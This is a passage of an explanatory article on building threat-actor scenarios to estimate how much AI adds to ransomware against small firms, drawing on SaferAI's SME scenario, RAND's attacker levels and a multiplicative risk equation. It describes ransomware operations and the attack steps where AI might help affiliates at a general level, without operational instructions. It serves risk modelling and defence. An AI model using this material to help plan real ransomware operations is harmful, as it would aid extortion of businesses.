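# Building a threat-actor scenario for estimating how much AI would add to ransomware operations

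## What is a threat-actor scenario, and why does an uplift estimate need one?

A threat-actor scenario is a short written account of hypothetical attackers that describes who they are, whom they attack, how they get in, what defences they meet and what they want. People who study AI misuse write such scenarios to estimate how much more harm criminals could do with a given AI system than without it, a question that is too loose to answer otherwise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios for the non-profit SaferAI and printed one in full, about a ten-person group that uses ransomware to extort small and medium enterprises (SMEs). Knowing how ransomware crime works helps explain why they had to settle so many details before estimating anything.

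### Ransomware as a business

Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer's data, usually by encrypting it, so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Early versions locked one machine at a time. In September 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency published a white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, which dates the workable business model to 2013, when one gang combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. By 2018 criminals were turning to the networks of whole organisations, which lose more when their systems stop and will pay more to get them back.

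As businesses got better at preparing for these attacks, criminals looked for more leverage and began to copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. Demanding payment for both the encryption and the theft is called double extortion. Some gangs now skip the encryption, and Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes this as a growing practice in 2026. According to NCSC, some groups encrypt the systems of manufacturers and logistics firms, which cannot work without them, but only steal data from law firms and healthcare services, where confidentiality matters more.

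Ransomware attacks are rarely the work of a single gang. The most common arrangement is ransomware as a service, in which an operator maintains the software and rents it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The operator typically supplies a web portal for making customised copies of the software and a leak site for publishing stolen data, and often a channel for negotiating with victims. The affiliate breaks into the network, steals the data and triggers the encryption. *Organised Cybercrime*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, credits this model with letting criminals specialise.

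Many affiliates break into companies by scanning the internet for business systems that lack the latest security fixes. Others buy access from an initial access broker, who collects ways into company networks, tests them, estimates each company's size and sells the good ones. NCSC put the price of a tested way into a valuable company at thousands of dollars, compared with under $100 for most stolen logins sold in bulk. Other services launder the proceeds.

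People also move between these roles. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes an affiliate who worked with at least four ransomware brands before launching his own service in September 2025. The new service listed 38 victims within weeks, which suggests that it started with a stock of networks that had already been breached.

Operators used to keep about 45% of each ransom, and NCSC reported that competition had pushed that share down. Murray and colleagues assume about 20%. Vectra AI's *Ransomware as a service explained*, a security vendor's guide and so a less rigorous source, gives 20% to 40%. At those rates, an affiliate would keep $60,000 to $80,000 of a $100,000 ransom and pay its own costs out of that. The split matters to an estimate because it affects how many groups find the work worth doing, though it doesn't change what the victim loses.

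Most victims do not pay, and Securelist puts the share of ransoms paid in 2025 at 28%. Estimates of total ransomware income vary widely. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives $820m in payments traced on blockchains, after a fall of about 8%. The security firm Rapid7 estimated $529.2m for the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* (2026). The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they count different things, and any estimate of what AI adds to ransomware has to start from figures this inconsistent.

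### Uplift, baseline and the trouble with a single answer

Uplift is the change in attacks, success or harm when attackers have a given AI system, compared with a baseline. The baseline is the estimate for the same scenario when AI gives the attacker no meaningful help. Attackers in the baseline can still have AI. Murray and colleagues let theirs have an AI system, as long as it cannot solve even the easiest of the security exercises they later use to measure capability.

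They took many of their baseline figures from the two or three years before their report, which they treat as a period before criminals widely adopted AI. A count of this year's attacks would be harder to use as a baseline because it probably already includes some uplift. Flashpoint observed criminals releasing AI agents that automate break-ins during the first half of 2026.

Murray and colleagues define separate measures for different kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI, divided by the number without it. They also look for target uplift, where AI lets a group that used to attack small firms take on larger and better-defended ones, but they have no simple formula for it. The ratios mean little without a baseline, because a threefold rise in a crime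 that costs $1m a year adds $2m, while a 10% rise in one that costs $1bn adds $100m.

How much AI helps ransomware depends partly on the attacker's skill. A novice who succeeds at some step of an attack 5% of the time could improve up to twentyfold, while a group that already succeeds 80% of the time could improve by at most a quarter, however good its AI. SaferAI's ten-person group has a baseline success rate of 80% at the last stage of the attack, carrying out the encryption, if it gets that far.

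AI may not always help beginners most, because a beginner may also lack money, criminal contacts or the ability to run a team, and better technical advice supplies none of these. Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, amateurs sending fraudulent emails got the largest estimated uplift from the best AI of autumn 2025, but Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between skill and uplift over the whole set. For elite state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell below the baseline, an odd result that they attribute partly to how their estimators handled uncertainty.

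Uplift also depends on the victim's defences. SaferAI's estimators thought that AI would hardly help an intruder spread from the first machine to the rest of a network divided into properly isolated sections, because better advice does not remove the barriers built into the network's layout. If the network has no such divisions, a competent group can get through without AI. At this step, AI would therefore help mainly against defences between these two extremes, which stop the group now but would not stop it if it had better help.

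How the group gets into a network matters for a similar reason. An AI system that is good at breaking into exposed servers is very useful to a group that does its own break-ins, but much less useful to one that buys access from a broker. The broker may well want the system, though.

SaferAI's pair of ransomware scenarios comes closest to a controlled comparison. Both use the same level of attacker, the same method of entry and the same kind of extortion. They differ mainly in the size of the victim, and larger victims tend to have stronger defences. As AI capability rose, the estimated number of groups attacking small companies increased, while the number attacking large ones barely changed.

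The uplift figures are estimates, not measurements, and for eight of the nine scenarios they came from a language model prompted to play several kinds of security expert. For the ninth, the SME scenario, nine human experts also gave estimates, and theirs implied much larger increases in risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results give reason to think that the uplift estimate changes with the scenario, but they are weak evidence of how much.

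A written scenario also helps experts estimate the same attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that experts who estimate narrow pieces of an attack may each picture a different mechanism. One might imagine an attacker tricking a hospital employee, while another imagines an attacker exploiting an unpatched server at a factory. Their combined estimates may then describe an attack that could not happen. A shared description reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people fill the gaps in any text with their own assumptions.

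### The risk equation

The estimate itself comes from four quantities multiplied together:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

An actor here is a whole group. An attempt is one try at breaking into a chosen victim, so scanning the internet for potential victims does not count. Success means completing every required step of the attack, whether or not the victim pays. Harm is measured in dollars and includes recovery costs as well as any ransom, since a victim that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems.

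Risk analysts in other industries often break risk into three terms: how often an event starts, how likely it is to be completed, and how much damage it does. Murray and colleagues split the first term in two because AI could raise it by drawing more groups into ransomware or by letting existing groups work faster.

As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each make 100 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $300,000. That makes 100 successful attacks and $30m of harm a year. If an AI system raises attempts to 150 per group and the success rate to 8%, there are 240 successful attacks and $72m of harm. Volume uplift is 1.5, efficacy uplift is 1.6, and the uplift in total harm is their product, 2.4.

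Because the four factors multiply, modest increases can produce a large increase in the total. A 20% rise in each would slightly more than double it, though none of those rises would seem alarming on its own. Errors compound in the same way, which is a good reason to be suspicious of a precise-looking total.

Multiplying the factors can also hide connections between them. A group that doubles its attempts risks more police attention, which may limit how long it can operate. If AI draws in new groups that are less capable than the existing ones, the number of actors rises while the average success rate falls. An estimator who adjusts each factor while holding the others constant can miss both effects.

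### The SaferAI SME scenario

SaferAI's description has five parts, and each of them feeds at least two of the four factors.

| Part of the description | SaferAI SME scenario | Factors it mainly feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | About ten people with about $1m, working as an affiliate; OC3 on RAND's five-level scale of cyber operations | Actors, attempts, success |
| Victim | Companies with 75 to 250 employees and $10m to $50m in revenue, especially those that depend on their IT systems | Actors, harm |
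| Entry route | Known weaknesses in internet-facing systems that the victim has not patched | Actors, attempts, success |
| Defences | Basic but competent: the fundamentals in place, and protection against the most common attacks | Success, harm |
| Intent | Money, through double extortion, with an average ransom of around $100,000 | Actors, success, harm |

Some of these links are obvious. Ten people have limited working hours, which limits the number of attempts, and a company's revenue limits the ransom it can pay. Others, such as the link between the entry route and the number of actors, are easier to overlook. SaferAI counts only the groups that break in the same way as the group in the scenario, which starts with no access to its victims. If SaferAI had assumed that the group buys access from a broker, it would have had to count a different set of groups and give them a different chance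 of getting in. An evaluator who changes one line of the description therefore has to revisit several numbers.

One row of a table can't give enough detail about the probability of success, because an attack is a chain of steps and AI may help with only some of them. SaferAI takes its steps from ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and describes as grounded in real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is a goal, such as gaining initial access or moving through the network, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls it the "why" of an action. A technique is a way of reaching that goal.

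Murray and colleagues kept 11 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK for the SME scenario. They dropped a tactic if an attack could succeed without it or if another step already covered it. The group has to succeed at every remaining tactic, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one, given success at the earlier ones. The required tactics also depend on the attacker's intent. Unlike a group that only encrypts, one that practises double extortion must collect data and get it out of the network, and either step can fail.

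According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the framework's April release split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the number of tactics for company networks to 15. This should make little difference to SaferAI's estimate for the SME scenario, which left out Defense Evasion as a separate step, reasoning that the chances for the other steps already reflect how well the group avoids detection.

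## How do evaluators choose which attacker, victim and method to model?

SaferAI's ten-person ransomware group belongs to one of nine scenarios. To choose them, SaferAI treated every cyberattack as a combination of an actor, a target and a vector (the method of attack), and removed combinations until few enough remained to model in detail. An evaluator can instead start with an amount of harm and work out who could cause it. The two approaches lead to very different attackers, and neither gives a representative sample of cybercrime.

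### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI started from existing lists of attackers, targets and types of attack so that others could repeat the exercise. The attackers come from RAND's five levels, and the targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors such as finance, healthcare and energy. The seven types of attack it began with come from a Google DeepMind study. That study's own method estimates the cost of an attack rather than its likelihood of success. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. Five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack would give that number.

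Murray and colleagues revised the lists before using them. Phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, so they consulted security experts and defined fuller attacks, such as ransomware or the sabotage of industrial equipment. They also merged the sectors into four groups whose members have similar weak points, attract attackers for similar reasons and suffer in similar ways when their systems stop. Banks and hospitals are both in the "financially attractive and data-rich" group.

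They then removed combinations. They favoured attacks that have been common, such as ransomware against companies, and dropped unrealistic ones, such as attacks on critical infrastructure by hobbyists, who generally can't carry them out. They kept a scenario only if they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference to it, by making attacks more numerous, more successful or feasible against better-defended victims. Finally, they removed near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds. The rules have no numerical cut-offs, so another team could apply them in good faith and end up with a different set of nine scenarios.

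| Scenario | Attacker level | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Data-rich organisations | Deceiving staff, including through fraudulent business emails |
| Data breach | OC2 | Data-rich organisations | Bought logins, then data theft and extortion |
| Access broker | OC2 | Data-rich organisations | Phishing and password-stealing software |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Data-rich organisations | Flooding systems with traffic |
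| Ransomware, small companies | OC3 | Data-rich organisations | Exploiting internet-facing systems, double extortion |
| Ransomware, large companies | OC3 | Data-rich organisations | Exploiting internet-facing systems, double extortion |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office systems to industrial controls, sabotage |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office systems to industrial controls, sabotage |
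| Espionage | OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Malware that changes its form, data theft |

### Why defences and intent do not vary freely

SaferAI considered two more dimensions, the victim's defences and the attacker's intent, but decided that the defences follow from the choice of target, and the intent from the actor and the vector. Adding, for example, three levels of defence and three motives would increase the number of combinations to consider from 560 to 5,040, and many of them would make no sense.

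The shortcut is fairly safe for intent, because the vector in the ransomware scenarios already includes double extortion, and a criminal group that extorts companies presumably wants money. But groups change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which increasingly skips encryption. Its motive is the same as before, but evaluators would have to remove the encryption step for the scenario to still describe the group.

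Defences are a bigger problem, because similar companies can have very different security. One firm with 100 employees may install security fixes within days, while another of the same size and revenue has nobody assigned to install them. The uplift against a typical victim can therefore differ greatly from the uplift across all victims.

In an invented example, a third of companies have weak defences, and a ransomware group breaks into them 40% of the time with or without AI. Another third have strong defences, and the group never gets in. AI raises the group's success rate against the middle third from 5% to 15%. An evaluator who models a typical company, from the middle third, will find a threefold uplift. But the success rate across all companies rises only from 15% to about 18%, a 1.2-fold uplift. Another drawback of SaferAI's approach is that defences change whenever the target does,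 so comparing small and large companies can't separate the effect of size from the effect of security.

### How much detail to include

The evaluator also has to decide how finely to describe an attack. It is hard for an expert to judge whether a group will get into a company's network, because they have to weigh every possible way in at once. It is easier to judge whether the group can exploit a known weakness in an unpatched server, and the evaluator can match that step to a test of the same skill in an AI system. Detail also makes an estimate easier to check, because when two experts disagree about the total, the evaluator can compare their answers for each step to see where they differ. Defenders can use the same breakdown to decide which steps are worth making harder.

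The methodology paper gives equal space to the drawbacks of detail. An expert who knows roughly how often such groups get in can answer the broad question without knowing how each break-in happened. Murray and colleagues warn that once the evaluator specifies the route, the model will inevitably miss some possibilities that the expert's broad judgment might have covered. The SaferAI SME scenario, for example, excludes a gang that logs in with a stolen password, even if it then robs the same company in the same way. Detail also means more work for experts. In that scenario, each expert estimates ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates, and the procedure has two rounds.

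Risk analysts have a standard way to account for routes to success that a model omits, a "leak" term that covers all of them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but leave it out for simplicity, which amounts to assuming that no other routes exist. This can make the estimated uplift too high or too low. Suppose AI raises the chance of success by the modelled route from 5% to 10%, and the group can also try a second, independent route with a 5% chance that AI doesn't change. Its overall chance rises from 9.75% to 14.5%, so the uplift is about 1.5, but the model gives 2. If AI helped only with the second route, the model would show no uplift.

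SaferAI's rules for splitting a step are sensible but hard to apply consistently. It keeps splitting until an expert could estimate each part and the parts separate the different ways AI could help. It stops when picking particular sub-steps would introduce more error than a broad estimate, which typically happens when there are data on how often a step works but not on how attackers do it. In scenarios with state attackers, SaferAI prefers to model initial access as a single step because their ways of getting in are often unknown or highly varied. It also doesn't split steps that nearly always succeed, since doing so would barely change the result.

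The most detailed option would be an attack tree of one network. An attack tree is a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the different series of steps that could achieve it. An evaluator could draw one for a typical company's network and use it to represent all similar companies. Murray and colleagues rejected this for three reasons:

- AI may help a lot in one network and very little in another, and a model of a single network would hide the difference.
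- There is little data on attacks against any specific network set-up.
- The tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect. With so many probabilities depending on one another, the model could also overfit, which means matching the few available data closely and failing elsewhere.

Murray and colleagues chose a single chain of ATT&CK tactics, which has at most 14 links and leaves out alternative paths. This makes the model much smaller but leaves more for the experts to work out. An intruder may have to move between machines several times in one attack, and the expert must combine those moves into one probability, accounting for the fact that a method that has worked once is more likely to work again. The expert also has to average over many different networks without seeing any of them. Murray and colleagues accept that using a single chain makes the questions harder to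 answer and may make the answers worse.

### Starting from the harm

SaferAI picks a type of crime and calculates the harm. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report for the AI governance research non-profit GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe instead started with $100bn of damage and worked out what an attacker would have to do to cause it. Van der Merwe concluded that it would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused.

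Van der Merwe then examined two ways an attacker could cause such a blackout, either by physically damaging critical equipment or by setting off a cascade of failures and preventing power from being restored. Neither is blocked mainly by one narrow technical obstacle that AI might remove. The main constraint seems to be organisational, since the attacker would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Van der Merwe derives the attacker's size and skill from the analysis, whereas SaferAI has to assume them at the start.

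The method can also show that a scenario is a poor basis for decisions. AI that let less skilled groups black out much of the United States would probably create more serious risks in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them outside active conflict. The report therefore concludes that the $100bn attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards of its own, and that $10bn attacks, which look qualitatively easier, may be a more useful threshold. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series also includes a risk model of AI-assisted computer worms that damage data.

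A method that looks for the worst single event will tend to overlook ransomware against small companies, which causes harm through many attacks. A search for catastrophes would probably never turn up the SaferAI SME scenario, for example, because if each successful attack cost $300,000, criminals would need more than 330,000 of them to cause $100bn in damage.

AI companies tend to start from the worst outcomes too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says threat modelling typically begins with the most severe possibilities, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Its report, which draws on discussions among members, recommends turning these into detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It says companies should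 state what tools, skills and resources the attack requires and which attacker intentions they are considering. They should then identify bottlenecks, the steps attackers find hardest, and consider linking them to tests of AI capability. The Forum also recommends updating threat models as criminals change their methods.

Most of this would fit SaferAI's approach. However, the Frontier Model Forum's list of what a scenario should specify doesn't include the victim's defences, even though several companies' danger thresholds refer to "hardened" or well-protected targets. The Forum says there is limited agreement on what counts as good security.

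The same thresholds mostly concern AI that helps novices or that attacks without human involvement. They generally do little to cover highly skilled attackers, though Microsoft's highest level includes well-resourced experts. An organised ransomware group in the middle of RAND's scale is neither a novice nor a state, and Amazon's threshold, which refers to a "moderately skilled actor", is probably the closest match. The Forum also leaves open how to treat uplift that is small for each attacker but large across all of them, which is how AI would most plausibly increase ransomware against small companies.

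### What the selection does to the results

SaferAI modeled only scenarios where it expected uplift, which is a reasonable way to save experts' time but means that the nine scenarios can't show how much AI helps cybercrime on average. If AI doubled the harm from three of ten equally harmful kinds of crime and had no effect on the other seven, total harm would rise by 30%, but an evaluator who modeled only those three would find that harm doubled. Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the risk in seven of their nine scenarios. Given how they chose the scenarios, this is poor evidence that AI increases the risk from most kinds of cybercrime.

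The selection matters less for the amount of harm that AI adds. In the same example, the seven unaffected crimes contribute nothing to the increase, so leaving them out does not change the added harm in dollars. But if evaluators leave out a crime that AI turns out to help with, their estimate omits the extra harm from that crime.

There is some reason to doubt SaferAI's guesses. Espionage and ransomware against large companies both passed this filter, but they were the only two scenarios whose estimated risk fell below the baseline. The language models acting as experts generated rationales in which the AI tools of the time would slow attackers down or mislead them. The fall is probably in part an artefact of the estimating, so it does not clearly show that SaferAI guessed wrong. But if SaferAI can be wrong about scenarios it kept, the same is true of those it rejected. Modelling a few rejected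 combinations, chosen at random, would be one way to check.

Favouring historically common attacks creates a different bias because, as Murray and colleagues admit, it may exclude new kinds of attack. They report experts' suggestions, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-driven worms, but argue that such attacks will probably be a small part of the total over the next 12 months. That seems plausible for a forecast made in December 2025, but the argument doesn't extend much beyond 2026. New crimes are also hard to express as uplift. If no unskilled hackers currently attack the control systems of uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attempts is zero, so an increase can't be expressed as a ratio.

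The scenarios cover even familiar crimes unevenly. Six of the nine involve the data-rich group of targets, and none involves transport and emergency services, another of SaferAI's four groups. A patient's death after an attack on a hospital would count only through its economic cost. Ransomware affiliates who buy access to victims' networks are covered only indirectly, as customers in the access-broker scenario. SaferAI estimated the damage done by those customers much more roughly than the broker's own work. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could link the broker model to a ransomware model.

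They also often had to narrow a scenario further while building it, to make the estimates more accurate. The nine totals therefore don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime, and covering much more of it at the same accuracy would take many more models. Even to generalize from the SME scenario to all ransomware, an evaluator would need to know what share of ransomware harm the scenario covers and whether AI affects the rest in the same way.

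The nine scenarios are better suited to showing that AI's effects differ between crimes. In some, most of the estimated change came from the number of attackers or the harm per attack, and in others from the chance of success. Even a biased selection can show that such differences exist, to the extent that the estimates are reliable.

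## Who is the attacker, and how large is the team?

SaferAI's scenario takes its figures of ten people and $1m from a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, devised for another purpose. They only roughly match an affiliate's work. Team size matters because it limits how many companies the group can attack in a year, and because AI might reduce the number of people needed for an attack.

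### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models. The report sorted hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC) to match defences to attackers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reused the definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect AI companies' research ideas.

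| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; skilled hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | Individual professionals; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
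| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1m | Major | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10m | Vast, with state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1bn | State-level, developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

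According to RAND, the titles are only examples, and the levels are thresholds along a continuum. OC3 covers operations roughly as capable as those of the ten professionals, as well as less capable ones that still exceed OC2. Ten people with $1m are therefore near the top of OC3. Three people spending $50,000 on one company would probably also count as OC3, because they exceed OC2. SaferAI used the top of the range as its typical group.

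OC3 also covers the widest mix of attackers. It includes insiders, who have much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already have access to the victim's systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping works for a company planning its security budget, but AI that is good at breaking in from outside is little help to an employee with a login. An evaluator who uses OC3 has to specify which kind of attacker they mean. SaferAI specifies a group that has its own attack infrastructure and starts without access to the victim's systems.

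### An OC3 group making smaller attacks

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that RAND's levels describe operations rather than actors. They define an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. A group can meet that definition while spending most of its time on much smaller attacks, as the group in their scenario seems to do.

If "several months" means three, ten people would put about 600 person-days into one operation. SaferAI allows its group roughly five person-days per attempt, less than a hundredth as much. Spending per attempt differs by a similar factor. If the group spent its whole $1m on about 150 attempts in a year, each would cost under $7,000, which is within RAND's budget for OC2. SaferAI also describes the attacks as opportunistic, meaning that any small company with the right unpatched system could become a victim. RAND's definition of OC2 explicitly includes opportunistic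 attacks by capable groups.

The group still differs from a lone OC2 hacker because it can reuse tools and experience from earlier attacks, so five days of its work may achieve more than five days of a newcomer's. But an expert who reads "OC3" and imagines ten professionals working on one company for months will probably overestimate the group's chances without AI, and so underestimate how much AI could improve them.

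The size of this error depends on the step. On a five-point scale of feasibility, RAND gives both OC2 and OC3 a 4 for exploiting software that the victim has not updated, which is how SaferAI's group gets in. It gives OC2 a 3 and OC3 a 5 for extending access once inside. The choice of level would therefore matter more after the break-in than during it. These scores are only a rough guide to ransomware, since they describe the most capable attackers at each level trying to steal an AI model from an average technology company.

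Skill varies even among real OC3 groups. At SaferAI's workshop for its human experts, some argued that AI would raise the average by helping the weaker groups, while others thought any established group already had the skills it needed. The label "OC3" doesn't resolve this disagreement, and a description of what the group can already do and how long it spends on each victim would help more.

### What the affiliate has to do itself

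In SaferAI's scenario, members of the group can specialise in customising malware, running servers, breaking into networks, negotiating or laundering money. But Murray and colleagues note that the operator often handles everything except the attack itself. Ten people is a large team for the attack alone, although this group also adapts the operator's tools and gains access to each network itself.

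The split between operators and affiliates limits which skills AI can usefully add. An AI system that writes excellent encryption software is of little use to an affiliate who already rents working software from an operator. It might be more useful to criminals who want to work without an operator. Some of SaferAI's experts thought newcomers could start that way, using old, publicly available ransomware code. Others doubted it, because a threat to publish stolen data is more credible from a gang with a known name and a leak site that people visit.

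For attackers who do want an operator, the hardest part of becoming an affiliate may be getting accepted, not anything technical. The experts cited LockBit, a once-dominant ransomware brand that asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin.

AI could help more with the work that still takes the affiliate's time. Someone has to go through internet scan results and decide which companies are worth attacking. Inside a network, people have to manually gain administrator rights, move between machines and find the backups, then disable security software and deploy the ransomware. Copying and encrypting the files takes little time because affiliates can already automate both. AI could research victims, adapt an exploit that fails on a particular system, or work out why a command didn't run.

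Technical skill may not be the main limit at the start of an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who judged that even OC1 attackers could use exposed passwords and badly configured systems, since these methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. The experts were considering the theft of research ideas, but other companies make the same mistakes. If skill is not the main limit, AI may help a competent affiliate target more victims without much improving its chance of getting into any one of them.

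Labour probably costs the group much more than tools do. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month. They are unsure what kind of group the estimate describes, but think it could plausibly cover a team of ten. They estimate that hardware and software cost a few thousand dollars a month. On those figures, the group's finances would hardly change if AI made hacking tools free, but could change a lot if it saved a third of the group's working time.

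### How many attacks ten people can make

SaferAI bases its capacity estimate on working time because neither money nor a shortage of victims seems to limit the number of attempts. The group pays the operator only when a victim pays, and there are tens of millions of small and medium companies, many of them slow to install security fixes.

It assumes that half of all attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average is:

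(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 5) + (0.25 × 10) = 4.25 person-days

SaferAI rounds this up to five person-days per attempt. Six of the ten members carry out attacks, and the other four maintain tools and infrastructure. Six people working five days a week provide 30 person-days, enough for six attempts. Murray and colleagues thought six a week was too many for ten people and that some members would have to wait for others, so they halved it to three. Over 52 weeks this gives 156 attempts, or about 150.

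The halving has the largest effect, and it is based on a judgment about management rather than on records of a real group's work. Without rounding 4.25 up to 5, the total would be about 180. Changing only the number of attackers, from six to eight, would make it about 200. Murray and colleagues think their capacity estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of about three, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 450. Their final baseline of 200 attempts a year also takes other evidence into account.

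The estimate of ten person-days for a full attack may be too high. Figures from the security company Secureworks show that the average time ransomware criminals spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. Several people could work at once during those hours, and choosing the victim and negotiating also take time. Still, ten person-days seems like too much work for such a short intrusion into a small company.

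Breaking down the average also helps show where AI could save time. If the first day of every attempt is spent breaking in, AI that made this step instant would cut the average from 4.25 days to 3.25, a saving of 24%, while AI that halved all the later work would save 38%. SaferAI's experts described finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits as the most time-consuming part, whereas the scenario's list of slow steps emphasises hands-on work inside the network. Both could be right if the four support staff write the exploits, because the 4.25 days don't include their time. In that case, AI could increase attempts by freeing some of the support staff to attack. Freeing two would give the group eight attackers and a third more attempts.

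AI that makes the group more successful can also reduce the number of attempts it makes, because successful attacks take longer than failed ones. Suppose that, in SaferAI's breakdown, AI turns a tenth of all attempts from one-day failures into ten-day attacks. The average attempt then takes 5.15 days, up from 4.25, and the group can make about 17% fewer attempts. The share of attempts that become full-length attacks rises from 25% to 35%, a 40% increase, but the number of such attacks rises by only about 16%. An evaluator who increases the success rate but keeps the number of attempts fixed will overestimate the effect, unless AI also makes the long attacks shorter.

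### More attempts, smaller teams or more groups?

Now suppose AI halves the work in every attempt, from five person-days to two and a half. The same six attackers could make about 300 attempts a year, or three of them could make the original 150 while the other three leave crime or start their own group. Each of these responses is plausible, but they affect different factors in the risk equation.

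The table shows the possibilities for an invented population of ten groups, on the simplifying assumption that a new group can manage without extra support staff.

| What happens to the saved time | Groups | Attackers per group | Attempts per group | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 6 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Groups attack more often | 10 | 6 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Groups shrink, and the others leave crime | 10 | 3 | 150 | 1,500 |
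| Groups split in two | 20 | 3 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Evaluator counts the saving twice | 20 | 6 | 300 | 6,000 |

The last row requires 120 attackers, but the population has only 60. An evaluator could easily make this mistake, because experts estimate each factor separately. An expert estimating the number of groups may reason that AI lets smaller teams do the work, so there will be more groups. The same expert may then estimate more attempts per group, because AI saves time. Both answers are sensible, but multiplying them counts the same saved hours twice. Checking that the attempts fit within the available working time would expose the error.

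The most likely response depends partly on why SaferAI halved its figure from six attempts a week to three. If the reason is that ten people can't keep track of more than three attacks a week, saving time on each attack won't raise the number, and groups will be more likely to shrink. If the reason is that people lose time waiting for one another, faster work could also reduce the waiting, and 300 attempts becomes believable. The experts at the workshop also disagreed about whether groups would want to attack more often, since that could attract attention.

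The simplest rule is to hold the team at ten, count any saved time as more attempts, and increase the number of groups only for people AI brings into this kind of crime. Evaluators who expect teams to shrink can count the saved time as more groups instead, but they then have to lower the number of attackers in each group. They also need to decide whether a three-person team with AI still belongs in the scenario. It would under RAND's definition, which compares an operation's capability to that of ten professionals, but not under a description that specifies ten people.

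Some of SaferAI's experts suggested that AI could also increase the number of actors in this scenario by leading existing OC3 affiliates to switch to small companies or to double extortion. Small companies would then face more attacks, but an evaluator estimating the effect on all ransomware has to subtract whatever those affiliates stop doing.

If the evaluator counts the saving only once, total harm is the same whether the saving goes into more attempts or more groups, but the explanation for the change differs. Murray and colleagues divide the credit for a change in risk according to how much each factor was multiplied. In the table, their method would attribute the doubling from 1,500 attempts to 3,000 entirely to attempts per group in one case and entirely to the number of groups in the other. They report that attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any of their nine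 scenarios. Most of the estimates came from language models, whose outputs cited the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. These are reasonable arguments, but the result may also depend on which factor the saved time was assigned to.

### Are real affiliates ten-person groups?

SaferAI took the number ten from RAND's definition, not from a survey of affiliates, and its own calculations imply that most affiliates are smaller. Murray and colleagues assume about 700 affiliates, of which roughly 200 are ten-person groups and the other 500 are one or two people. They give no source for this split, and it leaves out teams of three to nine people, which presumably exist. In their low and high estimates, the share of OC3 groups ranges from 10% to 50%.

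Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Coveware, a company that handles ransomware incidents for victims, to argue that double extortion takes more work and a broader range of skills than data theft alone, so several people often have to cooperate. This supports some kind of team, though not specifically a team of ten. They also cite a 2025 Coveware report that describes a growing number of lone affiliates following police action against the big ransomware brands, which suggests that such teams are becoming less typical.

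Another way to check is to compare what a ten-person group should achieve with what affiliates have achieved. At the scenario's success rate of about 10%, 150 attempts a year would produce 15 successful attacks. The records that Murray and colleagues collected show far fewer:

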